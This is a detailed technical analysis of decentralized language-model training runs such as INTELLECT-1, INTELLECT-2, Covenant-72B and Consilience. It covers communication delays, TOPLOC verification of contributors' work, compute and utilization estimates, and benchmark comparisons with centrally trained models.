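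These delays may not be directly comparable with INTELLECT-2's, because each INTELLECT-2 step contained eight weight updates, making its answers about 16 updates old when the cluster started using them. PRIME-RL didn't correct for their age, because the probability ratio r compares the current weights with those at the start of the training step, rather than with the older weights that produced the answer.

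### What overlapped and what may have waited

Sending 62 GB to the workers took 14 minutes on average, which gives:

62 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 840 seconds ≈ 590 megabits per second

The first finished file arrived about 10 minutes after the broadcast ended in TARGET-SHORT, and checking a file usually took less than a minute. These are the times for a whole step:

| Minutes | TARGET-SHORT | TARGET-LONG |
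|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting the weights | 14 | 14 |
| From the end of the broadcast to a full verified batch | 22 | 29 |
| Training on a batch | 22 | 21 |
| Total if nothing overlapped | 58 | 64 |

With a two-step delay, the cluster has the length of two training steps between publishing a set of weights and needing the answers generated with them. In TARGET-SHORT, the answers were ready after 14 + 22 = 36 minutes and two training steps took 44 minutes, so the batch arrived in time. In TARGET-LONG, the answers took 14 + 29 = 43 minutes and two training steps took 42, so the cluster would have waited about a minute.

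This fits the nearly perfect overlap that Jaghouar and colleagues report for the main run. But the workers also had to produce a new batch for every training step. If they needed the full 29 minutes for each batch and began the next one only afterwards, the cluster would have trained for 21 minutes out of every 29 and been idle for the other 8, or 28% of the time.

The actual loss was probably smaller, because fast workers could start on the next batch while slow ones finished the previous one. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report a measured idle time. This kind of waiting is easy to fix by adding workers, which shortens the time to fill a batch. Because workers don't communicate with each other, adding more increases traffic only for the relays.

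Four gaming cards were enough to take part in INTELLECT-2, but a worker also needed a much faster internet connection than average. Downloading every new version of the weights within one 22-minute step required about 380 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, the download would take 83 minutes, and by then the cluster would be almost four steps ahead. The relays kept only the last five versions, and the system usually rejected answers generated with outdated ones.

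### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

The training set contained 259,000 math problems and 26,000 programming problems. The model learns nothing under GRPO from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is zero (again ignoring length). If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 answers will be correct in 44% of groups, and if it solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 will be wrong in 85%.

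In Prime Intellect's tests, a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved when it trained on an unfiltered set of math problems, but improved clearly when the researchers kept only problems it had solved between one and four times in eight attempts. For INTELLECT-2, they had the same model try every problem eight times and, according to the launch post, kept those with a solve rate of 75% or lower.

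The cluster also filtered during the run, discarding every group of answers without a useful signal, while the workers kept generating more until the batch was full. This wastes answers but suits a decentralized run because it shifts more of the work to generating answers, which outside contributors can do.

Jaghouar and colleagues give the ratio of training compute to generation compute as about 1:4 in one place and 1:4.5 in another, so the workers supplied roughly 80% of the total. They describe this as a ratio of FLOP, which seems implausible because training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. For generation to use 4.5 times as many operations as training, the workers would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for each one the cluster trained on.

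Filtering may explain part of this, but it seems more likely that the ratio compares how much the GPUs could have computed while they were busy. Epoch AI points out that GPUs generate text inefficiently because they spend most of the time moving weights out of memory, so generation takes more GPU-hours than its FLOP count suggests. If so, outsiders supplied about 80% of the hardware time but a smaller share of the useful arithmetic.

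### The collapses in tests at 32 billion parameters

Two-sided clipping didn't remove every instability. In preparatory tests, the gradients of 32-billion-parameter models grew steadily throughout training, while those of smaller models remained stable. The model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, fell at first, then began to rise after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon after. Jaghouar and colleagues saw this in all their test runs.

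The INTELLECT-2 team tried several remedies. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model delayed the collapse but also slowed learning. Scaling down any gradient above a very low limit worked better, and the team used this in the final run, but it also only delayed the collapse. A separate collapse, which affected models of all sizes, came from a PyTorch feature that speeds up code by compiling it, so the team switched that feature off.

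QwQ-32B became unstable sooner than another 32-billion-parameter model built on the same pretrained base. The suggested reason is that QwQ-32B had already been through reinforcement learning, which may make further rounds harder. If so, starting from QwQ-32B both shortened the time available for training and left less room for improvement, which Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) gives as the reason for the modest gains on benchmarks. The collapses seem to be a problem of reinforcement learning on large models, and nothing in these tests links them to the use of scattered machines. However, the work on delays and learning rates suggests that training on old answers can make the problem worse.

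### How TOPLOC checks a worker's computation

An outsider who is paid for answers has reasons to cheat. Running a smaller model is cheaper, and so is stopping early. Repeating the computation to check it runs into the rounding problem that Nous Research faced with Psyche. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, found a way around it for text generation:

1. After every 32 tokens, the worker takes the activations from the model's last layer, which are several thousand numbers, and picks the 128 largest. Rounding affects large values much less than small ones.
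2. It encodes their positions and values in a proof of 258 bytes. Producing the proofs slows generation by only about 1%.
3. The validator feeds the finished text through the model and computes the same activations.
4. It compares them with the proof. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their rough size (the exponent), or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

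Checking is much faster than generating. The worker produces tokens one after another and reads all the weights from memory for each one, while the validator already has the text and can process it all at once. Jaghouar and colleagues report a speedup of up to 100 times. Validators can also check only a random sample of files, since workers don't know which files the validators will pick.

In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest workers with different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches. Adding an instruction to the prompt, even a short one telling the model to praise tacos, produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The threshold of 38 separated all the honest answers from the dishonest ones.

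TOPLOC has two gaps that matter for a run like this. By itself, it can't detect a worker that generates an answer with a small model and then runs the text through the large model once to get valid proofs. It also has trouble distinguishing models that differ only slightly, as consecutive versions of INTELLECT-2 did, so a worker that skipped a download and kept using the previous weights might well have passed. This would do little harm if the weights were only a step or two out of date.

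Prime Intellect added other checks to close the first gap and to catch cheaper tricks:

| Check | What the validator looks at | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC proof | Activations match a fresh computation | A different or compressed model, or a changed prompt |
| Token sampling | How probable the large model finds the chosen tokens; too many near zero is suspicious | A small model writing the text |
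| Ending | The answer reaches the maximum length or ends with a stop token of probability above 0.1 | Cutting answers short to save work |
| Choice of problems | The problems match a random seed based on the worker's address, the step and its earlier submissions | Picking easy problems or reusing old answers |
| Value limits | Rewards and advantages lie in a plausible range | Extreme numbers that would distort an update |
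| File format | The trainer can read the file | Files that would crash the trainer |

The sampling check was probably incomplete. A month after the release, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) stated that the original TOPLOC could not yet detect changes in how a worker picks its tokens, and introduced a second version that makes the random numbers behind each choice reproducible, so a validator can check the choice too.

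That version had a much larger test in *SYNTHETIC-2*, where contributors generated four million answers for a dataset. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 37 wrongful penalties, or about one per 100,000 answers. Verification typically took 25 times less compute than generating the answers again, and 25 is probably a more realistic figure than 100.

Scoring is another weak point. The workers calculated the rewards themselves, and the only listed check on a reward is that it lies within the permitted range. A worker who gave wrong answers a score of 1 would pass that check. For math problems, validators could catch this with little computation by comparing the answer with the known solution, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't describe such a step.

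### How many nodes took part

Epoch AI writes that INTELLECT-2 coordinated more than 800 nodes, but gives no source. The number doesn't appear in Prime Intellect's launch post, release post or technical report. The technical report thanks 18 contributors, mostly by username, and at least one of them appears to be an author. A contributor can run many nodes, so this short list doesn't disprove the figure.

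As a rough comparison, *SYNTHETIC-2* used 1,253 GPUs two months later, including 92 servers with eight GPUs each. That makes at most 609 nodes, counting every other GPU as its own node. With 800 nodes, INTELLECT-2 would have had more than a later project that Prime Intellect advertised for its scale. The 800 may refer to GPUs, or to every machine that ever registered, so the number is best treated as unconfirmed.

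A diagram by Jaghouar and colleagues shows workers ranging from 3090 GPUs to servers with eight H100s or eight AMD MI300X chips.

### What stayed central

Anyone with suitable hardware could generate rollouts, but Prime Intellect kept everything else under central control:

- **Training:** A trusted cluster computed every update, so no outsider could submit a gradient.
- **Relays:** All weights passed through servers that Prime Intellect trusted, and these accepted connections only from known workers.
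- **Orchestrator:** Besides assigning tasks, this program removed workers that stopped responding. A separate central service kept the list of machines that had signed up.
- **Validators:** Trusted machines decided which files reached the trainer.

A blockchain-style ledger recorded who had contributed but didn't run the training. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the orchestrator and the sign-up service were potential single points of failure, and they planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer system. The training cluster would still have been centralized, and it is the hardest part to distribute because it needs fast links and far more memory. For its next model, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect kept generation in a central cluster as well (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025).

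Gensyn, another company working on decentralized AI, removed the central trainer. In its paper *Sharing is Caring* (2025), each node trains its own model and shares its rollouts, which other nodes can also train on. Gensyn tried this with thousands of volunteers' nodes. Nodes don't have to send weights, and a slow node doesn't delay the others. But this produces many separate models, each limited to what one participant's machine can train, whereas INTELLECT-2's contributors all worked on a single model of 32 billion parameters.

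## Counting the compute used and the time lost

INTELLECT-2 started from a model that Alibaba had already trained, but the other four runs built their models from scratch. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token therefore puts those four on the same scale. For Covenant-72B, it gives:

6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The table adds three centralized runs for comparison. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two of them, K2 from the open-source project LLM360 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The third is the run that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) describes in *OLMo 2 32B* (2025).

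| Run | Type | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Decentralized | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1 | Decentralized | 10.2 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (evaluated checkpoint) | Decentralized | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Decentralized | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| K2 | Centralized | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
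| Llama 2 70B | Centralized | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| OLMo 2 32B | Centralized | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The largest decentralized run used a little less compute than K2 and about 40% as much as OLMo 2 32B. If Consilience had reached its planned 20 trillion tokens, it would have used 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as Covenant-72B.

These totals are approximate. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with each other, which takes more computation when texts are longer. Including it would add roughly a quarter to the total for INTELLECT-1, which trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, but only about 4% for Covenant-72B, which used texts of 2,048 tokens. The Pluralis-8B figure of 8.6 billion counts only trainable parameters. If its GPUs still multiplied by matrices of the original size, about 12 billion parameters, they did 3.6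 × 10²² FLOP.

### Why INTELLECT-2 isn't in the table

Almost all the compute behind INTELLECT-2 came from Alibaba, so its 32 billion parameters make the decentralized run look larger than it was. The run started from QwQ-32B, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. According to Ai2, OLMo 2 32B took a third as much compute to train as Qwen 2.5 32B, which therefore probably took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Crediting INTELLECT-2 with this would give it seven times the compute of Covenant-72B, although none of Prime Intellect's contributors took part in training Qwen 2.5 32B.

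Prime Intellect added much less compute. At about 22 minutes per step, two weeks allow around 900 steps, each with 4,096 answers. The target lengths in the main run averaged 6,000 tokens. If the answers were about that long, the weight updates took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even if every answer had reached the maximum of about 32,000 tokens, the updates would have taken about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute behind Qwen 2.5 32B.

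Generating the answers took additional compute, but the amount is hard to estimate because the cluster discarded many of them. Generating a token takes less arithmetic than training on it, so the workers would have had to generate a great many unused answers to change the overall estimate much.

### The gap to the largest centralized runs

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The estimate is meant as an order of magnitude. It covers runs of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would put the largest models anywhere from 6 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B was still in training then.

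Figures from Anthropic have since made the gap look smaller. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is better evidence than an outside estimate. Dividing 10²⁶ by each total gives these upper limits on the gap:

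| Run | 10²⁶ FLOP is at most |
|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 210 times as much |
| Consilience (evaluated checkpoint) | 350 times as much |
| INTELLECT-1 | 1,700 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | 3,900 times as much |

Most 2026 Claude models, then, used at most about 200 times the compute of the largest decentralized run. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic clarified that the figure for the Claude models includes reinforcement learning. The compute for their pretraining alone would be closer still to Covenant-72B's.

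"Most" allows for exceptions, however. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov considered 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, and guessed 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic had postponed to January 2027. These would be about 600 and 3,000 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. They are one person's guesses, but the gap to the largest models may be more than 200-fold. Kaplan's figure also covers only Anthropic, so Epoch AI's comparison with Grok 4 may still be right.

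A smaller gap in compute doesn't mean the models are closer in ability. Anthropic could train frontier models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP because its algorithms had improved. A decentralized developer with 200 times more compute would need comparable methods and data to get the same result.

Total compute is also a poor guide to how quickly a group could train something larger. Epoch AI compared the speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, with that of Templar, Covenant AI's network, at 9 × 10¹⁷. That would make Fairwater about 300 times faster. But the Templar figure is hard to reconcile with the Covenant-72B run, which a network that fast would have finished in six days.

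The settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply a much lower speed. In each round, a node processed 30 batches of 192 texts with 2,048 tokens each, or 11.8 million tokens. With 20 nodes and 1,270 seconds per round, including the exchange, this gives:

20 × 11.8 million tokens × 6 × 72.7 billion ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

This is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, and it widens the gap in speed to nearly 4,000-fold. At the average of 16.9 contributing nodes, Covenant-72B would have needed about 80 days of uninterrupted rounds. In that time, the Atlanta site could do about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. So the 200-fold gap reflects how much compute Anthropic used for most of its released models, and the largest data centers could supply far more for a single run.

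### Compute utilization and model FLOPS utilization

Developers of decentralized runs usually report efficiency as compute utilization, the share of time in which nodes are not communicating with other nodes. INTELLECT-1's nodes computed for 38 minutes, or 2,280 seconds, between exchanges. With nodes on three continents, the median exchange took 469 seconds:

compute utilization = 2,280 ÷ (2,280 + 469) ≈ 83%

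This measure ignores how well the GPUs work while they are computing. Model FLOPS utilization (MFU) includes that. It divides the arithmetic that the model needs by what the chips could have done at their peak speed in the same time. GPUs never reach 100%, because they also have to move numbers in and out of memory and wait for each other. Jaghouar and colleagues give both measures for INTELLECT-1:

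| Location of nodes | Median exchange | Compute utilization | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchanges (baseline) | None | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| North America, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

In every row, MFU is compute utilization multiplied by the baseline of 43.3%, so the baseline is the only new information MFU adds. The baseline seems correct. Each node processed about 1.05 million tokens per step in 22.8 seconds, which took about 7.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, counting attention. Nvidia specifies 989 trillion FLOP per second for each H100, so for a node with eight of them, MFU comes to about 44%.

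The 83% figure is somewhat favorable because it uses the median exchange time. A few very slow exchanges raise the average, which Jaghouar and colleagues put at about 10 minutes for the global configuration. Using that average would lower utilization to 79%. They also write that communication took 2% to 10% of total training time, which cannot be right for the global configuration, where it took 17% even by the median.

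Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* describes the overhead as minimal compared with centralized training. This is fair for nodes in the United States, which lost about 4% of their time to exchanges, but the global configuration lost a sixth or more, which is substantial. It is unclear how much of the run took place in each configuration, so average utilization could lie anywhere between the two.

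### How centralized runs compare

Centralized runs also fall far short of their chips' peak speed. Ai2 reported an MFU of about 38% for OLMo 2 32B on 1,280 H100s, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 405B. INTELLECT-1's MFU of 36% to 41% is close to both.

The comparison slightly favors INTELLECT-1. Its model was small enough to fit on one server, so the GPUs in each server communicated only over fast internal links for 100 steps at a time. Centralized runs on thousands of GPUs must exchange data between servers at every step, which lowers their MFU even on good networks. INTELLECT-1 therefore started from a higher baseline MFU, but communication over the internet removed part of that advantage.

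The same kind of calculation gives rough MFU figures for the two later runs. The Covenant-72B figure uses the speed above and a peak of 2.25 quadrillion FLOP per second for each B200. The Pluralis-8B figure is the run's 4.2 tokens per TFLOP of peak speed multiplied by the FLOP needed for each token.

| Run | Type | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, United States only | Decentralized | 41% |
| INTELLECT-1, global | Decentralized | 36% |
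| Covenant-72B | Decentralized | About 23% (estimate) |
| Pluralis-8B | Decentralized | About 22% (estimate) |
| OLMo 2 32B | Centralized | About 38% |
| Llama 3 405B | Centralized | 38% to 43% |

Covenant-72B has the highest reported compute utilization of any global run, 94.5%, but only about two-thirds of INTELLECT-1's MFU. One likely reason is that Covenant AI counted the time fast nodes spent waiting as computing time. Covenant-72B also used B200s, which are newer and faster than INTELLECT-1's H100s and may have been harder to use fully. Compute utilization alone would rank these two runs in the wrong order.

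### How many days INTELLECT-1 spent training

Neither measure includes time when the whole run was stopped. That time can be estimated by comparing the work done with the calendar time elapsed. Prime Intellect did not publish such an estimate for INTELLECT-1, but the technical report contains enough information to make one.

1. The final phase of training, in which the learning rate fell, began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through. The whole run therefore had about 74,700 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 93,000 steps.
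2. One hundred steps took 38 minutes, so each took 22.8 seconds.
3. At that speed, 93,000 steps take about 25 days. The run lasted 42.

The step count is consistent with the number of nodes. One trillion tokens divided by 93,000 steps is 10.7 million tokens per step, about what ten nodes would process, and ten is a plausible average for a run that grew from four nodes to 14. If "80%" refers to tokens instead of steps, the total would be slightly lower, because more nodes took part toward the end and each step covered more tokens. With 14 nodes in the final phase, the run would have had about 88,000 steps and needed 23 days.

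The exchanges, of which there were about 930, account for some of the remaining time. In total, they would have taken one day at the American median and five days at the global median.

| | Days |
|---|---|
| Computing | 25 |
| Exchanging updates | 1 to 5 |
| Not accounted for | 12 to 16 |
| Total | 42 |

By this estimate, INTELLECT-1 spent about 60% of its calendar time computing, well below the 83% to 96% that Prime Intellect reported. If ten nodes were available throughout, their MFU over the full 42 days was about 25%.

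The slow start also lengthened the run. A cluster of 112 H100s, the most INTELLECT-1 had at once, could have finished the same training in about 18 days at the baseline MFU of 43.3%. INTELLECT-1 took more than twice as long, partly because of exchanges and stoppages and partly because it had fewer GPUs for much of the run.

### Where the missing days may have gone

Jaghouar and colleagues mention several things that would have held up training, but most of them are too small to explain 12 days:

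- **Blocking joins:** Each one paused training for 30 to 60 minutes. Growing from four nodes to 14 took at least ten joins, or five to ten hours. Filling 12 days this way would have taken roughly 300 to 600 joins, and new nodes arrived only every few days.
- **Saving checkpoints:** Each save took 60 seconds. Even a save after every round would have added only about 16 hours.
- **Slow exchanges:** Some global exchanges took twice the median. If all of them had, they would have taken ten days in total, which still leaves about a week unexplained.
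- **Returning to a checkpoint:** After four of 12 nodes dropped out, the run repeated some steps. The estimate counts each step only once, so it treats the repeated work as lost time. How many steps the run had to repeat is unknown.

The rest was probably time spent waiting for someone to restart the software after it failed. The parallel all-reduces and the VPN were both prone to failure, and a single failure at night could easily waste several hours. Slow nodes may also have contributed, since the 38 minutes apply to servers with eight H100s working normally, and every node had to wait for the slowest one before merging.

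Centralized runs also lose time that MFU doesn't show. On OLMo 2 32B's cluster, 1,024 processes uploaded checkpoints at once and slowed the network so much that training nearly stopped. Ai2 says that saving less often and limiting upload speed increased the run's overall throughput by 30%. The developers noticed the problem because their software recorded both current speed and average speed since the start of the run, and the two differed widely. They also had to find servers that ran slowly without reporting any error.

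A well-run cluster loses much less time than INTELLECT-1 apparently did. Meta reported that more than 90% of the elapsed time in its Llama 3 405B run went to useful training, despite frequent interruptions. Meta had a large engineering team and full control of the hardware, whereas Prime Intellect was using new software on other people's machines.

Pluralis-8B suggests that a decentralized run can come fairly close to Meta's figure. At its typical speed of 170,000 tokens per second, training on its 500 billion tokens would take 34 days, about 85% of the 40 days the run lasted. It achieved this despite far more arrivals and departures than INTELLECT-1 had, and it didn't pause for newcomers as INTELLECT-1 did. Much of INTELLECT-1's lost time therefore probably came from immature software, which later developers could improve without faster internet connections.

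## Comparing the finished models with centrally trained ones

Compute totals and utilization don't show how good the resulting models are. The final loss doesn't settle this either, because it depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Pluralis-8B's loss of 2.41, for example, can't be compared with that of a model trained on other text. Developers therefore use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and report the percentage that a model answers correctly. Most of these are multiple-choice, so even a model that guesses gets some right:

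| Benchmark | Task | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, four options | 25% |
| ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge | School science questions, usually four options | About 25% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science questions, four options | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a description of an everyday activity continues, four options | 25% |
| PIQA | Choosing the better of two ways to do a household task | 50% |
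| WinoGrande | Deciding which of two words fits a gap in a sentence | 50% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math problems without options | Near 0% |
| AIME | Competition math problems with a whole number from 0 to 999 as the answer | Near 0% |

Scores also depend on the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a five-shot prompt also includes five solved examples before it, which usually raises the score. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU in its developers' five-shot test and 32.7% when Lidin and colleagues tested it zero-shot. A comparison between one model's five-shot score and another's zero-shot score could therefore be off by several points.

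### INTELLECT-1 and the first Llama models

The closest centralized models to INTELLECT-1 are two of Meta's first Llama models, from 2023. Both used 1 trillion tokens, as INTELLECT-1 did, and their sizes lie on either side of its 10 billion parameters. Jaghouar and colleagues compared them using five examples for MMLU, ten for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC-Challenge:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
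|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5% | 72.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1% | 78.2% | 50.4% |
| Llama 13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9% | 81.1% | 56.1% |
| MPT-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 26.8% | 77.4% | 46.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 26.2% | 78.2% | 47.6% |

Linear interpolation between the two Llama models gives estimated scores of about 41% on MMLU, 80% on HellaSwag and 53% on ARC-Challenge for a model of INTELLECT-1's size. INTELLECT-1 scores about 4, 7 and 1 points lower, respectively. On HellaSwag, it scores below even the 7-billion-parameter models.

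The shortfall can't be attributed to decentralized training, because the models also differ in their training text and recipe (the architecture, learning rates and other settings). Such differences can have a large effect even among centralized models. In the table, Llama 7B beat MPT-7B and Falcon-7B by more than 8 points on MMLU, twice INTELLECT-1's estimated shortfall, although all three are about the same size and Falcon-7B trained on more tokens.

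The choice of training text probably explains part of INTELLECT-1's uneven results. More than half of it was educational web pages, which resemble MMLU's exam questions more than HellaSwag's everyday scenes. But INTELLECT-1 also benefited from datasets more than a year newer than Llama's, because developers had learned a lot about filtering web text in that time. A centralized run on the same text might have beaten the Llama models, in which case the true shortfall would be larger than the table shows.

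Epoch AI used the developers' published results to estimate that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This is close to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small programming model from Alibaba that, according to Epoch AI, came out around the same time and used a similar amount of compute. Epoch AI concludes that the loss of performance from decentralized methods looks modest.

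The comparison is less favorable to INTELLECT-1 than it sounds. The same compute could have trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on nearly 7 trillion tokens. Developers train small models for that long because small models are cheap to run, but a larger model trained with the same compute would normally be better. INTELLECT-1 has almost seven times as many parameters, so it should have scored higher. However, Alibaba was a much more experienced developer and probably had better data.

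### The effect of post-training on INTELLECT-1

Post-training raised INTELLECT-1's MMLU score from 37.5% to 49.9% but hardly changed its HellaSwag score. On MMLU, the chat version overtook Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model, although its base model had been almost 8 points behind Llama 2 7B. It also scored slightly higher than the larger Llama 2 13B chat model on GSM8K (38.6% compared with 37.2%).

Arcee AI's explanation was that merging and distillation had "healing effects" on a model trained with DiLoCo. But some centralized models improved by similar amounts in their own post-training:

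| Model | Training | MMLU, base model | MMLU, chat model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Decentralized | 37.5% | 49.9% | +12.4 |
| Amber (LLM360) | Centralized | 24.5% | 36.0% | +11.5 |
| MPT-7B | Centralized | 26.8% | 36.3% | +9.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Centralized | 45.3% | 47.2% | +1.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | Centralized | 54.8% | 53.5% | −1.3 |

INTELLECT-1's improvement after post-training is little evidence that decentralized training had harmed the base model. Amber and MPT-7B, which were trained without DiLoCo, gained about as much. The large gains were in models with weak base scores, perhaps because the test's format had kept those scores below the models' actual ability. INTELLECT-1 also learned from the outputs of Llama-3.1-405B, which could account for some of its gain.

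### Covenant-72B, K2 and Llama 2 70B

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B zero-shot against two centrally trained models of similar size. K2 used slightly more compute than Covenant-72B, and Llama 2 70B used about 1.75 times as much.

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
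| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| PIQA | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B did better than K2 on three tests and worse on four. It beat Llama 2 70B on two. These are good results for a model that strangers trained together over the internet, and they make it unlikely that the method severely hurt the model's performance at this size.

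Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came entirely from the annealing phase, the last 1.3% of its training text. About 27% of the text in this phase was instructions with answers, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% math. The rest was ordinary web text, included so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned. Before annealing, Covenant-72B was about 3 points behind both centralized models on MMLU. Annealing raised its score from 62.5% to 67.1%. The other six scores changed by less than a point, and four of them fell.

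An earlier comparison fits this explanation. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, compared the model's first saved version with versions of K2 from a similar stage of training. Covenant AI's model was ahead on both ARC tests and slightly behind on HellaSwag and MMLU. At the end of the run, it was still ahead on ARC and behind on HellaSwag, but it had overtaken K2 on MMLU.

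Lidin and colleagues attribute the remaining differences mainly to data and training recipes, not to the network. This is plausible, but data and recipes could also explain why Covenant-72B won some tests. Its main dataset, DCLM, is a carefully filtered collection of web text that dates from 2024, after Meta released Llama 2. Good data could have hidden a loss of quality from compressing the updates.

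Covenant AI says it can't count Covenant-72B's training tokens exactly, because participants send only pseudo-gradients and may speed up their own training code. It estimates the total from the number of participants and the standard settings, with a correction for failed uploads. If participants processed more tokens than this, Covenant-72B used more compute than is usually estimated, and the comparison with K2 makes it look better than it should.

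The chat versions differ more. These are some of the results, with the same number of examples for all models on each test:

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | Llama 2 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4% | 67.9% | 63.1% |
| GSM8K | 63.9% | 79.0% | 52.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 26.3% | 19.1% | 10.7% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 55.0% | 69.8% | 63.2% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 64.7% | 45.5% | 40.7% |

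Covenant AI did this post-training separately, on 14.8 billion tokens, so the scores reflect its choice of training examples as well as the decentralized run. The IFEval lead over Llama 2 is probably exaggerated, because Lidin and colleagues ran the Llama chat models without their usual conversation format. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 30.9% in their test, compared with 45.8% in the INTELLECT-1 report.

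### Why Consilience scored so low

Consilience did much worse than its size and compute would suggest. Lidin and colleagues used the same zero-shot tests:

| Benchmark | Chance level | Consilience (40 billion) | INTELLECT-1 (10 billion) | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | About 25% | 31.1% | 44.8% | 45.1% |
| ARC-Easy | About 25% | 55.8% | 71.8% | 73.8% |
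| HellaSwag | 25% | 63.7% | 70.3% | 76.2% |
| PIQA | 50% | 76.1% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 35.2% | 43.8% | 44.2% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 57.0% | 63.3% | 69.4% |

A model can score at chance level on MMLU and still have learned something. MPT-7B, Falcon-7B and Amber were working language models, and they also scored close to 25%, even with five examples. But they were much smaller than Consilience. Falcon-40B, a centralized model from 2023, has about as many parameters as Consilience and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, mostly web text. It scored far above chance on MMLU, so model size and the amount of text can't explain Consilience's result.

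A testing error is possible but unlikely to be the whole explanation. Consilience's architecture didn't work with the software that Lidin and colleagues used for the other models, so they ran Consilience with different software. But a badly loaded model would probably do badly on every benchmark, and Consilience came within 3 points of Llama 2 7B on PIQA.

The training data probably accounts for much of Consilience's weakness on MMLU and ARC. The model was trained on FineWeb (general English web text), FineWeb-2 (text in other languages) and The Stack v2 (computer code). None of these concentrates on the educational material that helps with exam questions, and the text in other languages left fewer tokens for English. The data explains the HellaSwag result less well. Falcon-7B was also trained mostly on general web text, and it scored 78.2% on HellaSwag with ten examples in the prompt. Such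 examples raised Llama 2 7B's score by only about 2 points, so they can't account for most of Consilience's 14-point deficit.

Consilience almost certainly missed the usual annealing phase, in which the learning rate falls, and the omission could have lowered all its scores. Covenant-72B's final phase can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because Covenant AI had already lowered the learning rate before that phase began.

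Of the possible explanations for Consilience's low scores, the optimizer matters most for decentralized training and is the hardest to test. Consilience was over 30 times larger than the models in the DeMo experiments, and its nodes sent only the signs of their coefficients. If this discarded too much information, it would have lowered all the scores, which is consistent with the results.

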